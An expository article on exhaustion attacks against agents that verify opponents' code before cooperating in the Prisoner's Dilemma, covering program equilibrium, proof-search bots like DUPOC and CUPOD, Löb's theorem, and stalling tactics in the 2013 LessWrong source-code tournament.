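# Exhausting the computation of agents that verify before they cooperate

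## Cooperation that depends on checking the other side

A conditional cooperator is an agent that cooperates only if it has verified that the other side will cooperate. It may be a computer program, a company or a server on a network. Verifying takes time, and in an exhaustion attack, a hostile partner exploits this by making the check so long that the agent runs out of time, gives up, or stops checking its partners altogether.

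Suppose a buyer and a seller trade through software. Before releasing payment, the buyer's program runs a copy of the seller's program to check whether it will deliver the goods. An honest seller's program answers within milliseconds, but a dishonest seller adds an endless loop that runs before the program can answer. Without a time limit, the buyer's program waits until the deal lapses. If there is a limit, it must pay or refuse when time runs out, with no more evidence about whether the seller will deliver than it had at the start.

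Agents that check each other can also exhaust their computation when nobody is attacking them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes the philosopher Peter Danielson's agents, which are programs that can read and run one another. If two of these programs each try to find out the other's move and do the opposite, they may "enter endless loops, unable to make any move at all".

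### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard model of the choice that the buyer and the seller face. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation tried the game out on two colleagues in 1950. Each player either cooperates or defects, without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the payoffs, with player A's first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
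| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists write T for the temptation to defect against a cooperator (here 3), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (2), P for the punishment of mutual defection (0) and S for the "sucker's payoff" of cooperating alone (−1). Any game with T > R > P > S is a Prisoner's Dilemma. These numbers arise if cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3.

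If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting is better for A either way, and the same holds for B, so both defect and get 0 when both could have had 2. To escape this, a player would have to make its move depend on the other's. In a single round with simultaneous moves, neither player can see the other's move first, but if the players are programs, they can read each other's code.

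### Programs that read each other's code

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) let players submit programs instead of moves. Each program can read the other's text before it returns "cooperate" or "defect". He then considered a very short program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

When both players submit this program, the texts match and each player gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ, the opposing program defects, and the deviator gets at most 0. Neither player gains by switching, which makes the pair of programs a program equilibrium. This one yields mutual cooperation in a single round, without a contract or future rounds in which to retaliate. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) traces the program to papers by McAfee in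 1984 and Howard in 1988, and calls it CliqueBot because it cooperates only with the clique of its own copies.

Tennenholtz also proved more generally that, in any game, programs of this kind can sustain every achievable set of payoffs that gives each player at least the minimum the others could hold it to. In the table above, that minimum is 0, because a player who faces certain defection does best by defecting too. Checking the other side's code can therefore sustain unfair bargains as well. If one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60% of the time, their average payoffs are 0.8 and 2.4, and the worse-off player still prefers 0.8 to the 0 it would get by breaking the arrangement.

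CliqueBot's check takes about as little computation as a check can. CliqueBot compares its opponent's code with its own character by character. It can stop at the first mismatch, and it never needs more steps than its own code has characters. No opponent can push the check past that limit, so an exhaustion attack fails.

The check accepts only exact copies. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that adding a comment to a program, which doesn't change how it runs, is enough to make it defect against its near-copy. Writing one copy in C++ and the other in Python has the same effect. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies such games at Carnegie Mellon University, says in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026) that an extra space would also cause defection, as would putting the "defect" branch before the "cooperate"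 branch. Two authors who both want to cooperate would then lose 2 each because their layouts differ. An author can add a list of other acceptable programs, but LaVictoire and colleagues object that this still requires the authors to have anticipated one another.

A more flexible check has to examine what the opponent's program does rather than how it is worded. One such check is proof search, in which the agent looks for a formal proof, up to a set length, that the opponent's program will cooperate. This can work for programs that differ in wording or language, but finding a proof may take a great deal of computing.

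The other way is to simulate the opponent by running its program to see what it would do. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) favours simulation for opponents such as large neural networks, because it may be impossible to prove anything about their output. The best-known weakness of simulation is that two agents that simulate each other can loop forever.

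Language models can now do an informal version of this by reading the code and predicting what it will do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and still 84% of the time after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings. This method tolerates the harmless differences that defeat CliqueBot. The researchers also had a model write the competing programs itself and revise them after seeing the opponent's previous code, which put into practice a setting that theorists had long studied on paper.

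It is unclear how often real agents will be this transparent. Oesterheld gives the example of a charity that publishes the code it uses to decide what to donate, so that others can make their own donations depend on that code. He notes that trading firms keep their programs secret because one firm's gain is usually another's loss. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) extends the idea to companies that can read each other's bylaws.

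Much of the theory avoids exhaustion by assuming that every program finishes. Tennenholtz used a programming language without loops, which guarantees this, and added that programs in any other language would have to reach a decision whatever the other players submitted. A program that runs its opponent without a limit fails this requirement, because some opponents never finish. More than twenty years later, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, still allow only programs that halt against every other program in the set. The assumption is reasonable for proving theorems about equilibria, but anyone who deploys a checking agent against unknown opponents has to enforce it, usually with a limit on computation.

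### Budget, default action and cost ratio

An agent's budget is the most time, steps, proof length or tokens (the chunks of text that a language model processes) that it will use on one check. Its default action is what it does if the budget runs out before it gets an answer.

An example from Critch and colleagues shows how much these two settings can affect the outcome. Their agent searches for a proof that the opponent will defect, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. They match it with a program that ignores its input and always defects. With a budget of ten characters, the agent finds no proof, because none is that short, so it cooperates by default. Under the payoffs used here, it gets −1 and the defector gets 3. With a budget of a billion characters, the proof fits easily, so the agent defects against the same opponent and both get 0.

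That agent extends trust until it finds a reason not to, so strictly it is not a conditional cooperator. A conditional cooperator searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and defects if it finds none. As long as its proof system is sound, no opponent can leave it with −1. The drawback is that it also defects against a partner that would cooperate but whose code is too complex to analyse within the budget, and both then miss the payoff of 2 they could have had.

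The cost ratio is the time the defender spends computing divided by the time the attacker spends causing that computation. If an attacker spends one second preparing an input and the victim spends a thousand seconds on it, the ratio is 1,000. The dishonest seller's endless loop takes almost no time to write and works on every buyer who runs the code, so only the buyers' computing budgets keep the ratio finite. A budget limits the computation in a single check, but an attacker who can trigger many checks can still make the total large.

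### What an attacker may want

Whether exhausting a checker is worth the trouble depends on what the attacker hopes to get, and three aims need separating.

One motive for exhausting a verifier's computation is to be trusted without being verified. This works only against an agent that cooperates by default, as in the ten-character example, where the attacker gets the full temptation payoff of 3. Against an agent that defects by default, the attacker gets at most 0, while a legible and honest program would have earned 2. Defecting by default therefore removes this motive in the plain single-round game.

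The choice of default action does not protect a program from an attacker who wants it to pay for the computing or miss a deadline. Filan recalls entering a tournament for such programs in which the organisers disqualified any entry that ran too long. Under a rule like that, an opponent who can stall a simulating program can get it disqualified whatever its default action is, unless the program stops itself in time. A partner may also mistake a program slowed by an attack for one that plans to defect. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, which models players with limited computing power, concludes that an opponent who spends too long computing is probably planning to defect.

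The remaining aim is to make checking require so much computation that the victim gives it up. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example in which checking costs money. Alice has $100,000 and may entrust it to an AI system from a company called Bobble. If the system is honest, it earns $50,000, which the two sides split. If it is dishonest, Bobble takes the whole $150,000. Without a way to check, Alice keeps her money in the bank. If she can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the system in isolation first, there is a new equilibrium in which she checks five times in six and otherwise trusts blindly, and Bobble cheats 7% of the time. The average gains are then $16,250 for Alice and $25,000 for Bobble.

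As the check gets more expensive, Alice still checks five times in six, but Bobble cheats more often, in proportion to the price. At $15,000, Bobble cheats 15% of the time and Alice's average gain falls to $6,250. Bobble's average gain stays at $25,000 at every price up to $20,000, which the payoffs imply is the most a check can be worth to Alice. Above that price she never buys one, so the game is the same as it was without checking and neither side earns anything. Bobble therefore has no reason to make its system expensive to inspect, and a strong reason to keep the price below $20,000.

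Exhausting an agent's computation so that it stops checking its partner seems to benefit an attacker only if the agent keeps cooperating afterwards, which some agents may do. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines (2020)* compares strategies for repeated games in which finding out what the partner did lowers a player's payoff each round. The baseline is tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, so it has to check every time. When checking lowers the payoff by more than a negligible amount, strategies that come to trust a partner and check less often can do better than tit for tat, but they are also easier to exploit.

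### Evidence from systems that are not games

Most of the evidence about exhaustion comes from systems that nobody designed as cooperation games. A server that verifies a signed internet address before passing it on and a blockchain node that checks a transaction have no payoffs T, R, P and S. To apply a finding from such a system to cooperation games, one has to state who checks whom and what counts as cooperating. In the first example, the server is the checker, and it cooperates by accepting the address record and giving the user an answer.

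The attacker's aim often differs from a player's aim in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Someone who floods a server with slow checks usually wants the server to stop working, not to trust them. Measurements from such attacks are therefore good evidence of how high the ratio of the server's computation to the attacker's can go in practice, but much weaker evidence of whether a partner who stands to gain from cooperation would attack at all.

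## The 2013 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament with visible source code

In the summer of 2013, Alex Mennen ran a tournament on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, for programs that could read each other's code. He knew of no earlier contest of the kind. His *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (2013) lists 21 entries, all written in Scheme, a language in which one program can easily run another's code. Each program played one round against every other program. In each round, it received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return "C" or "D". The prize for the most points was half a bitcoin, then worth about $50.

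Mennen gave entrants a sample program that simulates its opponent playing against CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. If the opponent cooperates in the simulation, the sample program cooperates too. The simulation has no time limit, so an opponent that took more than ten seconds to choose a move would use up the sample program's entire time allowance.

### Payoffs for a program that fails to answer

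Mennen expected some programs to crash or run out of time, so he added a third outcome, "Other", for anything except a valid move. A program that ended in "Other" scored as if it had cooperated, while its opponent scored as if the program had defected. The table gives the resulting points, with program A's first.

| | B cooperates | B defects | B fails to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 2 |
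| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **A fails to answer** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

Failing to answer always earns one point less than defecting. Making the opponent fail doesn't help either, because a program scores the same against an opponent that fails as against one that defects. Mennen concluded that nobody would have a reason to stall or to trick another program into stalling.

This holds for an entrant who wants as many points as possible, but the prize went to whoever ranked first. A reader pointed this out to Mennen before the deadline. When two programs defect against each other, both get 1. If one makes the other run out of time, it still gets 1 and its rival gets 0. Mennen agreed, but he thought the effect would be small in a large field. He also argued that a program careful enough to examine its opponent's code was probably looking for a way to cooperate, and that stalling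 it would be a mistake. The reader replied that the lost points could add up if every capable entrant stalled whenever mutual defection was otherwise certain.

The effect of stalling on a defecting staller's score depends on what its opponent would have done. If the opponent would have defected too, stalling leaves the staller's score at 1 and lowers the opponent's from 1 to 0. If the opponent would have cooperated, stalling lowers the staller's score from 3 to 1, and the opponent gets 0 either way. So stalling never raises the staller's own score. It improves the staller's margin over that opponent only if the opponent would have defected more than two times in three.

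Another reader suggested counting every missing answer as a defection, but Mennen kept "Other". The change would have closed the gap, because a stalled program would then get 1 against a defector, the same as if it had answered.

### Quinn's nine-second wait and "Hawkbot"

An entrant called Quinn wrote a program that cooperated with CooperateBot, and against anything else waited nine seconds and then defected. This kept the program within the time limit, but an opponent that simulated it once had only about a second left to decide, and one that simulated it twice needed 18 seconds and ran out of time. Quinn reasoned that anyone who ran the program twice would find out that it defects and defect in return. Quinn could then get only one point from them, and so "might as well lower their score by 1" by making them time out.

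The wait took almost no computation because the program slept. It worked because Mennen's limit was on clock time; the wait would barely have counted toward a limit on the number of steps. Quinn's program also had to wait the same nine seconds in its own rounds, so a much longer wait would have made it forfeit.

Quinn had heard that other players might delete such waits from an opponent's code before running it, so the program included a timing test that could never come out true in normal play. The test was meant to detect a simulation and mislead whoever was running it. Nobody deleted any waits. A plain wait is the easiest kind of delay to remove, because the program gives the same answer without it. A delay is harder to remove if it comes from a long calculation on which the answer depends.

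After the results came out, a reader proposed a purer version of the idea called "Hawkbot", which would stall for 9.999 seconds and then defect. The reader thought it would do extremely well against any program that tried to run it. BloodyShrimp, one of the entrants, called Hawkbot "awful" and objected that a player gets at most one point from an opponent that fails to answer. Another reader added that any sensible opponent would put a timer on its simulations. Hawkbot's inventor admitted misreading the payoffs.

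Quinn replied that 1 against 0 is still slightly better than 1 against 1, which is true for a player who cares about rank. BloodyShrimp's objection is true for a player who cares about points, because Hawkbot scores no better than a program that defects at once, and scores worse whenever the program it keeps from answering would have cooperated.

A different reader had considered looping forever whenever the opposing program was very short, on the theory that such a simple opponent would appear only in a simulation. But three people submitted CooperateBot, which is about as short as a program can be, so this strategy would have looped in three real rounds and scored 2 points in each instead of the 3 available for defecting.

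### Timers as a defence

Four of the most elaborate entries, by selbram, BloodyShrimp, nshepperd and So8res, ran code in separate threads, which was the practical way in that version of Scheme to abandon a simulation that took too long. Several of the simulating programs used such timers to limit each check, and defected by default if the check ran out of time. One reader planned an entry, never submitted, that would have defected if the opponent was slow in an easy test, but perhaps cooperated if it was slow in a test where an honest program might also need a while.

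HonoreDB's program had no timer. It simulated its opponent twice against a program that always defects, and HonoreDB did not have time to add what the thread calls "obvious safeguards". Against Quinn, the two simulations would have taken 18 seconds, so the program timed out and scored 0.

A timer didn't protect a program from its own bugs. The entry by nshepperd crashed whenever it simulated a program that ran other code in the usual way, even if that program wasn't trying to attack it. The crash happened because the test environment differed from the one nshepperd had expected.

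The organiser, Mennen, also had trouble enforcing time limits. When he tested an automatic ten-second cut-off on an endless loop, it took about 18 seconds to act, because the system did not guarantee that a sleeping thread would wake on time. He then planned to watch the clock, stop slow programs by hand and discard any answer that took more than ten seconds. A reader warned him that the entrants' programs would start their own timers inside one another's simulations, and that these would far outnumber his single timer.

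### What the delay earned

Programs that chose their moves at random took the top three places. Margaret Sy won with 39 points, ahead of rpglover64 with 38 and THE BLACK KNIGHT with 36. All three programs ignored the opponent's code. Sy's program defected 80% of the time, and the other two defected half the time. Random opponents are a problem for a program that checks by simulation, because an opponent may cooperate in the test, prompting the program to cooperate, and then defect in the real round.

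Luck also mattered a great deal, since each pair met only once. Three identical copies of CooperateBot scored 24, 26 and 28. A reader therefore ran the whole tournament another 100 times, which took a day. Across those runs, the copies averaged between 26.06 and 26.12, and Quinn moved from joint seventh to first.

| Entrant | How the program played | Single run | Average of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
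| Quinn | Waited nine seconds and defected, except against CooperateBot | 33 | 37.08 |
| selbram | Simulated its opponent, but defected in every round of the single run | 34 | 36.15 |
| Margaret Sy | Defected at random, 80% of the time | 39 | 34.95 |
| BloodyShrimp | Simulated its opponent | 34 | 34.37 |
| So8res | Simulated its opponent | 33 | 32.93 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Cooperated or defected at random, half the time each | 36 | 32.48 |
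| rpglover64 | Cooperated or defected at random, half the time each | 38 | 32.03 |

The delay can explain little of Quinn's first place. A defector gets 1 whether its opponent defects or times out, so no timeout can have added to Quinn's total.

The outcomes of the single run account for all 33 of Quinn's points. The program scored 6 points by cooperating with the three CooperateBots. It defected against the other 17 opponents and scored at least 1 point against each, a minimum of 17 points in total. The other 10 points must have come from five of those 17 opponents cooperating, which gave the program 3 points each time instead of 1.

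Comparing Quinn with selbram's program helps separate the effect of the delay from the rest of Quinn's design, because selbram's program defected against everyone in the single run without deliberately waiting. Its 34 points are what an unconditional defector gets if seven of its twenty opponents cooperate. Three of those seven were the CooperateBots. Selbram's program got 3 points from each of them and Quinn got only 2, so Quinn had to make up 3 points against other opponents.

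In the 100 runs, Quinn's program scored higher on average than selbram's. If selbram's program always defected, the averages imply that about five opponents other than the CooperateBots cooperated with it in a typical run, and about seven cooperated with Quinn's. Two extra cooperators are worth 4 points, which offsets the 3 points Quinn's program gave away and leaves it about 1 point ahead.

The extra cooperation most likely came from the program's treatment of CooperateBot, which had nothing to do with time. Quinn cooperated with CooperateBot "in hopes of tricking" entries such as Watson Ladd's, which judged an opponent by how it played against CooperateBot. These entries finished their checks in time but reached the wrong answer about Quinn's program. Mennen's sample program would have made the same mistake. It would have seen Quinn's program cooperate with CooperateBot, cooperated itself,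 and scored 0.

The delay could still have helped Quinn's rank by taking points from rivals, but the programs that might have overtaken Quinn were hard to stall. Of the six that came next in the 100 runs, three ignored their opponents' code and three used threads. Selbram's program scored 34 points, which is consistent with no timeouts. Twenty defections that all count give 20 points plus 2 for every cooperator, which is always an even number, and a single timeout would have made the total odd.

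Quinn named HonoreDB's program as one that did time out. It finished the single run in 20th place with 23 points. If it had defected against Quinn, it would have had 24 points and shared 18th place, still nine points behind Quinn. Quinn wasn't certain that it would have defected, because *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* records that it cooperated with selbram's program, which defected against everybody. If it would have cooperated with Quinn too, Quinn lost 2 points because of the delay, and HonoreDB's score was unaffected.

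So the nine-second wait did at most a little damage to weak entries. This doesn't show that stalling is harmless, because this was one small field in which the leading programs happened to be immune. Quinn led selbram by only 0.93 points in the 100 runs, and with a margin that small, taking one point from the right rival could decide who wins.

### What later contests changed

In 2014, another LessWrong member ran a follow-up tournament with eleven entries, in which each pair played 100 rounds in a row. Programs could no longer read one another's code, but they could run it and choose the history of moves it was given. The time limit fell from ten seconds per round to five. The organiser also supplied a command that ran a simulation for a set number of microseconds and reported if it had not finished by then, so entrants no longer had to build their own timers.

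A program that ran out of time now counted as defecting. When a reader proposed waiting until the last possible millisecond to answer, an entrant objected that this would only make a simulating opponent defect, "which isn't what you want". A cooperative partner was also worth far more over 100 rounds than it had been in a single round.

Entrants in 2014 therefore tried to write programs that were quick to simulate. DavidMonRoBot, which shared first place with CheeseBot, limited its own simulations to a few hundred milliseconds so that other programs could run it without timing out. It also used a time limit to test whether its opponent was simulating its partners, by running the opponent against a program called TimeoutBot. If the opponent was simulating them, DavidMonRoBot played tit for tat; otherwise, it looked a few rounds ahead to see whether it could defect without being punished. In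 963 of the 1,000 repeats of this tournament, the same three programs cooperated with one another to the end and tied.

Nested time limits caused trouble again. One reader wrote a joke program, TrollBot, that did the opposite of whatever its opponent did in simulation, and found that it beat one of the organiser's sample programs 500 to 0 every time. The command for limiting a simulation was catching interruptions meant for the simulations around it, so some time limits did not work as intended. An agent that relies on a budget can lose because the code that enforces the budget is wrong.

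Other organisers disqualified slow programs, as in the contest that Filan entered on the prediction-market site Manifold. *Who will win the second installment of the Manifold iterated prisoner's dilemma* sets a looser rule for the next contest. Each program ran in isolation inside a web browser and could do anything except start hundreds of endless loops. These loops would keep running after the organiser stopped the program, slowing down the whole tournament. The organiser promised to disqualify any such program before it played.

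Rewarding rank gives entrants a motive to harm rivals, and time limits and disqualification don't remove it. Filan realised after his contest that his best plan would have been to enter two programs that cooperated with his third and defected against everyone else, and to bet on the third. Mennen had prevented this by allowing only one entry per person.

Oesterheld discusses the general problem in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. Paying every entrant in proportion to points would remove the incentive for spite, but it would also pay people just for entering, and an entry fee to prevent that might bring the contest under gambling law. He proposes splitting the entrants into two groups at random. Each program would play only against programs in the other group and be ranked only within its own. If Quinn and HonoreDB had been in different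 groups, the lost point could have changed HonoreDB's rank but not Quinn's. However, each program would meet about half as many opponents, so its score would be a less reliable measure of how good it is.

Oesterheld guesses that spite matters little in simple Prisoner's Dilemma contests, because they offer few ways to hurt an opponent at little loss to oneself. Quinn found one, but its small effect fits Oesterheld's guess. Oesterheld also expects the incentive for spite to weaken as the field grows, since an opponent picked at random is then unlikely to be a close rival. The incentive returns if only a few programs can realistically win and they can recognise one another.

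The split works only if people accept the separate rankings. If the organiser publishes the programs, anyone can play them all against each other and announce an overall winner, and entrants who care about that ranking have a reason to be spiteful again. Mennen did publish the programs in 2013, and a reader who had downloaded them produced the 100-run ranking that put Quinn first.

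## Programs that search for a proof before they cooperate

Critch and colleagues define two short programs that have become standard examples of checking by proof search. DUPOC(k) stands for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and CUPOD(k) for "cooperate unless proof of defection". The number k is the budget, measured in characters of proof. Slightly simplified, the code is:

```
def DUPOC(k)(opponent):
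    if proof_search(k, "opponent cooperates with DUPOC(k)"):
        return C
    else:
        return D

def CUPOD(k)(opponent):
    if proof_search(k, "opponent defects against CUPOD(k)"):
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

The function proof_search runs a proof checker on each string of up to k characters in turn. It returns True as soon as the checker accepts a string as a proof of the statement in quotation marks, and False if the checker accepts none. The proofs use a formal system such as Peano Arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. Such a system can describe any program by encoding it as a number, so the opponent's author may use any programming language.

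Both programs assume that the system is sound, which means that it proves only true statements. This gives each of them a guarantee:

- No opponent can exploit DUPOC. If DUPOC cooperates, it has found a proof that its opponent cooperates. Since the system is sound, the opponent does cooperate.
- CUPOD never exploits an opponent. If CUPOD defects, it has found a proof that its opponent defects. Since the system is sound, the opponent does defect.

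These guarantees hold for every k, but CUPOD's guarantee protects its opponent rather than itself. CUPOD lost to a plain defector when its budget was ten characters, but not when it was a billion.

DUPOC(10) makes the opposite mistake. It cannot prove in ten characters that an unconditional cooperator cooperates, so it defects and gets 3 while the cooperator gets −1. Too small a budget therefore hurts DUPOC's partner, whereas it hurts CUPOD itself. If the partner is another DUPOC, both defect and each gets 0 instead of 2.

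### Two copies of the same program

Two copies of DUPOC(k) cooperate whenever k, the budget for the proof search, is large enough. The proof seems impossible because each copy cooperates only after proving that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove about the first, and so on without end. No finite proof could contain such a regress. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, who had around five minutes to discuss it, what the program would do. About 95% expected the search to fail and the program to defect.

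Two copies of DUPOC cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a formal system can prove that a particular statement is true if it has a proof. Löb showed that the system can then prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "the copies cooperate". If it has a proof, each copy finds the proof and cooperates, which makes the statement true.

Löb's original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs. LaVictoire and colleagues apply it to idealised agents with unlimited computing power, and credit Vladimir Slepnev with the first proof, in 2012, that two such agents cooperate. A real program can search only for proofs up to some length, so proving that real programs cooperate requires a bounded version of the theorem. Critch proved one in 2016. He called the program FairBot, and he and his co-authors later called it DUPOC.

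The argument starts with a sentence that refers to itself: "If this sentence has a short proof, the two programs cooperate." Suppose it has a short proof. The system can verify that proof and conclude that the programs cooperate. This gives a proof of cooperation that fits within k characters, so the programs would find it and cooperate. Therefore, if the sentence has a short proof, the programs cooperate. This is the sentence itself, so the reasoning has proved it. The reasoning is also short, so the sentence has a short proof, and the programs cooperate.

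To put this in symbols, let Prov(n, s) mean "statement s has a proof of at most n characters", and let p(k) mean "DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy". DUPOC's code ensures that Prov(k, p(k)) → p(k), and the system can prove this for all k at once. Now choose a length g(k) that grows faster than log k, but slowly enough that the system can verify a proof of g(k) characters using far fewer than k characters. For all large enough k, the following steps hold:

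1. **ψ(k) ↔ (Prov(g(k), ψ(k)) → p(k)).** This is the sentence that refers to itself. A standard result in logic, the diagonal lemma, guarantees that it exists.
2. **Prov(g(k), ψ(k)) → Prov(k, p(k)).** A short proof of ψ(k), combined with a verification of that proof, gives a proof of p(k). Its total length is less than k.
3. **Prov(g(k), ψ(k)) → p(k).** This follows from step 2 and the fact that Prov(k, p(k)) → p(k).
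4. **ψ(k).** Step 3 is the right-hand side of step 1.
5. **Prov(g(k), ψ(k)).** Steps 1 to 4 form a single proof of fixed length that covers every large k. Filling in a particular k adds a number of characters proportional to log k, so the result fits within g(k).
6. **p(k).** This follows from steps 3 and 5.

The length of the proof of p(k) for a particular k is also a constant plus a multiple of log k. For large k, this is well below the budget, so both searches find the proof.

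The two programs can differ. LaVictoire and colleagues consider two implementations, each of which cooperates if it finds a proof that the other cooperates. A proof that both cooperate would therefore make both cooperate, so Löb's theorem applies to the statement that both cooperate. Unlike copies of CliqueBot, the programs can be written in different languages, and can even use different proof systems if these have enough in common.

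Critch and colleagues also extend the result to programs that act partly at random. Each program looks for a proof that the other cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. With q = 0.9 and a large k, both copies cooperate at least 80% of the time, or 81% if their random choices are independent.

Two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, by the same argument. A proof that they defect would make both defect, so for large k the proof exists and both find it. With a tiny budget, they would find nothing and cooperate by default. More computation therefore lowers each copy's payoff from 2 to 0.

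Critch and colleagues see a lesson for institutions. Two organisations may cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection. If they then open their records to each other, each may become confident that the other will defect, and defect in response. Critch and colleagues suggest that organisations adopt DUPOC-like policies before becoming transparent. This is an analogy, since no organisation searches through every proof up to a given length, but combining a trusting default with more information does carry a risk.

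Löb's theorem can also defeat the purpose of a defensive rule. DIMCID, another program from the same paper, defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues gave it as an easy exercise to show that DIMCID cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that with a large budget it defects against everyone. An "if" statement counts as true when its first half is false, so a proof that DIMCID defects also proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Such a proof would therefore make DIMCID defect, and by Löb's theorem one exists, whatever the opponent does.

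The theorem does not give the value of k above which its result holds. Critch thought it reasonable to expect that verifying a proof inside the system takes space proportional to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound for their own system, a polynomial of degree 16. That is enough for the theorem, because the argument only requires verifying proofs that are very short compared with k. But the sixteenth power of log₂ k is larger than k until k reaches about 10³², so this bound gives no guarantee for smaller budgets, though the true threshold may be far lower.

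### DUPOC against CUPOD

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DUPOC meets CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, at least for large k. The two programs are nearly mirror images with C and D exchanged, but the symmetry does not extend to the proof checker. If the system represents cooperation as 0 and defection as 1, for example, a fact about one move might have a shorter proof than the matching fact about the other. If the symmetry were exact, the conjecture would follow, because the programs would have to make opposite moves and DUPOC cannot cooperate while CUPOD defects.

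In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues settled the question for a proof system that treats the two actions, C and D, the same way. One of its axioms states that one action is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. Swapping C and D throughout a valid proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length.

DUPOC looks for a proof that CUPOD cooperates with it. Exchanging C and D turns such a proof into a proof that DUPOC defects against CUPOD, which is what CUPOD looks for. So either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CUPOD would defect even though DUPOC had proved that it cooperates, which is impossible if the proof system is sound. Both searches therefore fail, so DUPOC defects by default and gets 3, while CUPOD cooperates by default and gets −1.

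This holds at every budget. The researchers checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. A larger budget protects CUPOD from a plain defector, but no budget protects it from DUPOC.

The table gives the payoffs for both programs, with the first player's payoff first. "Tiny" means too small for any relevant proof.

| Match | Tiny budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
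| DUPOC and DUPOC | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| CUPOD and CUPOD | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| DUPOC and CUPOD | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| DUPOC and an unconditional cooperator | 3, −1 | 2, 2 |
| DUPOC and an unconditional defector | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| CUPOD and an unconditional cooperator | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| CUPOD and an unconditional defector | −1, 3 | 0, 0 |

### What a failed search costs

These results are stated in terms of proof length and don't account for the time it takes to find a proof. The search function that Critch and colleagues wrote builds its strings from Python's 100 printable characters, so each extra character of budget multiplies the number of strings by 100. On a computer that checks a billion strings per second, a failed search takes 10 seconds for a budget of k = 5 characters, about 28 hours for k = 7 and about 3,200 years for k = 10. CUPOD(10) would run for all that time without detecting a program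 that does nothing but defect, because its budget is too small.

DUPOC has to run its full search even against the simplest opponent, an unconditional defector one line long. No proof exists that the defector cooperates, so DUPOC tries every string before it defects. It does enormously more computation than the defector, even though the defector's author may never have thought about DUPOC's computing time.

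Oesterheld had pointed out that proof search might be impractical because the computation it needs grows exponentially. Critch and colleagues reply that the order of the search matters. If the first string the search tries is the proof that two DUPOCs cooperate, both programs finish in a fraction of a second. The bounded version of Löb's theorem does not depend on the order, and real theorem provers use heuristics instead of searching alphabetically. Critch and colleagues accept that the proof would differ somewhat between implementations, so a search that has to allow for more variety will be slower.

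The reply works when a short proof exists. Checking a proof takes time roughly proportional to its length, so a good guess avoids almost all of the search. When no proof exists, every candidate fails, whatever order the prover tries them in. A prover that builds candidates only from valid proof steps has fewer to try, but the number still grows exponentially with proof length.

Any faster method also faces a general obstacle. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most k characters is as hard as any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. A method that always decided this in polynomial time would show that P = NP, which most researchers doubt. A good search order therefore reduces the computation DUPOC needs to cooperate with partners it can verify, but not the computation it uses when it meets a defector.

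The obvious remedy is to limit the search by time as well as by proof length. DUPOC remains safe, because it defects when time runs out. However, Löb's argument relies on the premise that if a proof of cooperation exists, the program cooperates. With a time limit, this holds only for proofs the search reaches in time, so two DUPOCs are guaranteed to cooperate only if both search orders place the right proof early enough.

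Critch and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that an ordinary computer could run a match between such programs that ends in mutual cooperation, but they left implementing such a match as an open problem. In 2026, Duclaux and colleagues still worked out how their programs behave by proving theorems about them, because running the searches was impractical.

### How much work an opponent can force

An opponent can make DUPOC's search take a lot of computation only if there is no short proof that the opponent cooperates and no short proof that it defects. This is difficult for a program that runs and stops. If the program halts after t steps and does no proof search of its own, a record of the computer's state after each step is in effect a proof of the program's output, and its length is polynomial in t.

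Pudlák (2016) relies on a special case of this in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*. If a string is a valid proof of some statement, even a weak system of arithmetic can prove that it is valid, with a proof only polynomially longer than the original. A proof checker is a program that halts, and the same reasoning applies to other programs that halt.

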